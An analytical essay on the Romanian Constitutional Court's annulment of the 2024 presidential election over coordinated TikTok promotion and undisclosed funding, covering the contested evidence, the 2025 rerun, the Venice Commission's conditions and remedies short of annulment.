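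Two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result. The court ordered a recount of every ballot and confirmed the result on December 2. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the whole electoral process. As many as 37,000 people had already voted abroad, according to OSW (2024), a Polish research institute.

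The notes dealt mainly with TikTok. About 25,000 accounts, some almost inactive since 2016, had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. One user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. Influencers had posted material that helped him but had not labelled it as political advertising. The notes also reported more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems, but the recount had found no sign that anyone had changed the result.

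Romania's constitution makes the Constitutional Court responsible for ensuring that presidential elections follow the proper procedure. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the Constitutional Court reasoned that voters have a right to accurate information and to protection from unlawful influence. It found that unlabelled promotion had misled voters and that the platforms' algorithms had given one candidate an unfair advantage. Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025) explains that Georgescu had also declared zero campaign spending, which the notes contradicted.

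The court also blamed the opaque use of artificial intelligence, but the published evidence was mostly about coordinated accounts, paid influencers and hidden money. It is therefore misleading to cite Romania, as people often do, as the first election that a court annulled because of AI. *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment* (Rachieru, 2026) reports that when the presidency restated the court's three grounds in November 2026, it listed social media algorithms with undisclosed funding, unlabelled advertising and the false declaration of spending, and did not mention AI-made content. TikTok's recommendation algorithm is a form of AI, and the operators of fake accounts may have used AI to write comments, but nobody has shown that deepfakes or chatbots won Georgescu votes.

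### Whether the campaign changed the Romanian result

The presidency argues that the court did not need to measure the campaign's effect. It says the effect was clearly decisive because Georgescu was polling at 3 percent two weeks before the vote and then won 23 percent.

This argument is stronger than it first looks. Georgescu won about 1.8 million more votes than a 3 percent share would have given him, and he finished only about 350,000 ahead of Ciolacu in third place. If the unlawful promotion brought in a fifth of those extra votes, and those voters would otherwise have stayed at home or backed minor candidates, it put him in the runoff.

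But the polls can't show what caused the rise. They may have missed people who already supported him, and other voters may have liked his lawful videos or wanted to punish the governing parties. A candidate who became popular honestly on social media could rise just as fast.

Romania's 2025 rerun suggests that much of the support for nationalist candidates was real. Georgescu and another nationalist, George Simion, together won about 37 percent in November 2024. In May 2025, with Georgescu barred from running, Simion alone won 41 percent in the first round. Some of those votes may have come from anger at the annulment, so the result can't establish how many votes the TikTok campaign had won six months earlier.

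It is also unclear who was behind all of the promotion. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a former governing party, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said it had never meant to promote him. The false-flag problem is therefore a practical one, because one party's spending can be mistaken for another's manipulation even by accident.

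The evidence is still in dispute two years later. The presidency concedes that the court ruled on incomplete evidence, but says that later checks have confirmed that evidence. In November 2026 Laura Gherasim, an MP for Simion's party, AUR, published a 436-page report that called the annulment an abuse of power and denied any Russian interference. She also denied that TikTok had ever reported tens of thousands of accounts promoting AUR and Georgescu. TikTok's report was still on its website, according to Veridica's *AUR prezintă propriul raport despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*. Simion complained, more fairly, that President Nicușor Dan had still not published the official report on the annulment that he promised during his campaign.

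Judges disagree too. In *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* (Ilie, 2026), the court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, says the decision drew the world's attention to the risks of digital technologies and AI. In *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR* (Novacovici and Hera, 2026), former president Augustin Zegrean calls the annulment a black stain on the court's history.

### How Romania's losers responded

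By annulling the result, the court turned Georgescu, the first-round winner, into a loser. He and AUR called the ruling a judicial coup but asked supporters to stop protesting in the streets, according to PISM (2024), another Polish institute. Lasconi, who had also qualified for the runoff, objected too, and she and her supporters suggested that the ruling would help Ciolacu's Social Democrats, who had narrowly missed the runoff. If that was the aim, it failed, because the governing coalition's candidate came third in the rerun.

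Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared it inadmissible in February 2025. He relied on the right to free elections, which covers only the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of the legislature. The court therefore did not consider whether the annulment was justified.

In March 2025 the electoral bureau rejected Georgescu's candidacy for the rerun, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion in the runoff on May 18 by 53.6 percent to 46.4, a margin of about 830,000 votes. Simion conceded that night. Two days later he alleged interference by France and Moldova and asked the court to annul this election too, for what he called the same reasons as in December. The court rejected his request unanimously, and Dan took office on May 26.

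Simion's challenge relied on the argument that manipulation of voters can justify annulling a result, and he could model it on the first annulment. A court can reject such a challenge for lack of evidence, but it can't easily convince his supporters that it would have treated the other side the same way.

| | Austria, 2016 | Romania, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the case | The losing candidate's party | The court itself |
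| Main breach | Staff mishandled postal ballots | Hidden funding and unlabelled promotion |
| Votes affected | 77,769 | Unknown |
| Margin that mattered | 30,863 | About 350,000, over third place |
| Main evidence | Election files and witnesses at public hearings | Declassified intelligence notes |
| Candidates in the rerun | The same two | First-round winner barred |

Turnout in Romania rose from 52.6 percent in the annulled round to 53.2 percent in the first round of the rerun and 64.7 percent in its runoff. That doesn't show that Romanians trusted elections, because people also vote when they are angry or afraid of the other side. Surveys taken before and after the annulment would have trouble isolating its effect, since the surprise result, the ruling and the ban on Georgescu all came within four months. It would have been better to survey the same people after each of these events, and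 to ask about the count separately from the campaign and the court.

Georgescu's conduct after the annulment is in dispute. *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* (Dumitrescu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the High Court allowed his trial to begin, along with that of the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others, on charges of actions against the constitutional order. A conviction would mean that his public call for calm did not reflect what he was planning. It would not show that the annulment was right, because the court that annulled the election has to be judged on what it knew at the time.

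### The Venice Commission's conditions

The Venice Commission declined to judge the Romanian facts, but set out when a court may annul an election:

- Annulment is a last resort. The court must establish significant irregularities that may have influenced the outcome, though proof that they did so would be "too high a hurdle".
- The decision must state the violations and the evidence precisely. Classified intelligence can provide context but cannot be the only basis.
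- The candidates concerned must be able to submit evidence and arguments. If the court acts on its own initiative, it must explain why it is convinced that the irregularities may have changed the outcome.
- Success on social media is not a violation. The court has to find that someone broke a rule, for example on campaign funding.

The Commission accepts that outsiders, including foreign states, can do enough damage to justify annulment. But it warns that judges will find it hard to decide when support from other social media users counts as part of a candidate's own campaign.

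The Romanian ruling meets some of these conditions better than others. It named specific breaches of the rules on labelling and funding, and the court did not have to guess what voters thought to find that the spending declaration was false. The intelligence was no longer secret, but the public had the agencies' summaries and could not check most of the underlying data. Georgescu told the European Court of Human Rights that he had no chance to refute the accusations. Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* argues that the ruling breached most of the Commission's principles, and the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH also sees several violations.

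The weakest part is the effect on the outcome. Countries differ over how likely that effect must be to justify annulment. Estonia and Serbia allow it if irregularities might have changed the result, while the Commission lists Romania among the countries that seem to require that a change was more likely than not. The poll figures make a decisive effect quite plausible, but they don't show that it was more likely than not.

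### Remedies short of annulment

Regulators have an easier job before the vote than judges have after it. During a campaign, they can order a label or block an account once they show that someone broke a rule, without working out how people would otherwise have voted. In Romania, the electoral bureau had already issued a decision about labelling, and the country's defence council complained after the first round that Georgescu's TikTok videos did not comply with it. Enforcing that decision before November 24 would have been far less drastic than cancelling an election. But if officials, who are often chosen by governing parties, act too hastily and wrongly take down a candidate's videos in the last week, a later apology won't restore the lost audience.

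Disclosure leaves the decision with the voters. The defence council discussed the intelligence on November 28, ten days before the runoff, but the president published it only on December 4. If he had released it at once, voters could have weighed it before choosing between Georgescu and Lasconi. That would have worked well for voters who regretted backing Georgescu, but it could not have helped Ciolacu, who had already lost in the first round. In a single-round election, disclosure after the vote would come too late to help any voter or candidate.

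Penalties are even slower. The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok after the first round and was still asking it for evidence in October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). TikTok could be fined up to 6 percent of its turnover, enough to make a platform more careful next time. Fines are less likely to deter a candidate, because the presidency is worth more than any likely fine. Disqualification is a stronger threat, but it also prevents supporters from voting for their preferred candidate. According to a 2009 Venice Commission survey, most member states let a candidate whose violations had caused an annulment stand again.

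A rerun is the only one of these remedies that can undo a corrupted result, and losers are more likely to consent to it if they can see the evidence and stand again. Austria offered both. Romania published only part of its evidence and barred Călin Georgescu, who had come first, so his voters had a new grievance before the second campaign began. There may be good reasons to bar a candidate, but a criminal court should normally establish them first, and Georgescu's trial had not started when Romanians voted again.
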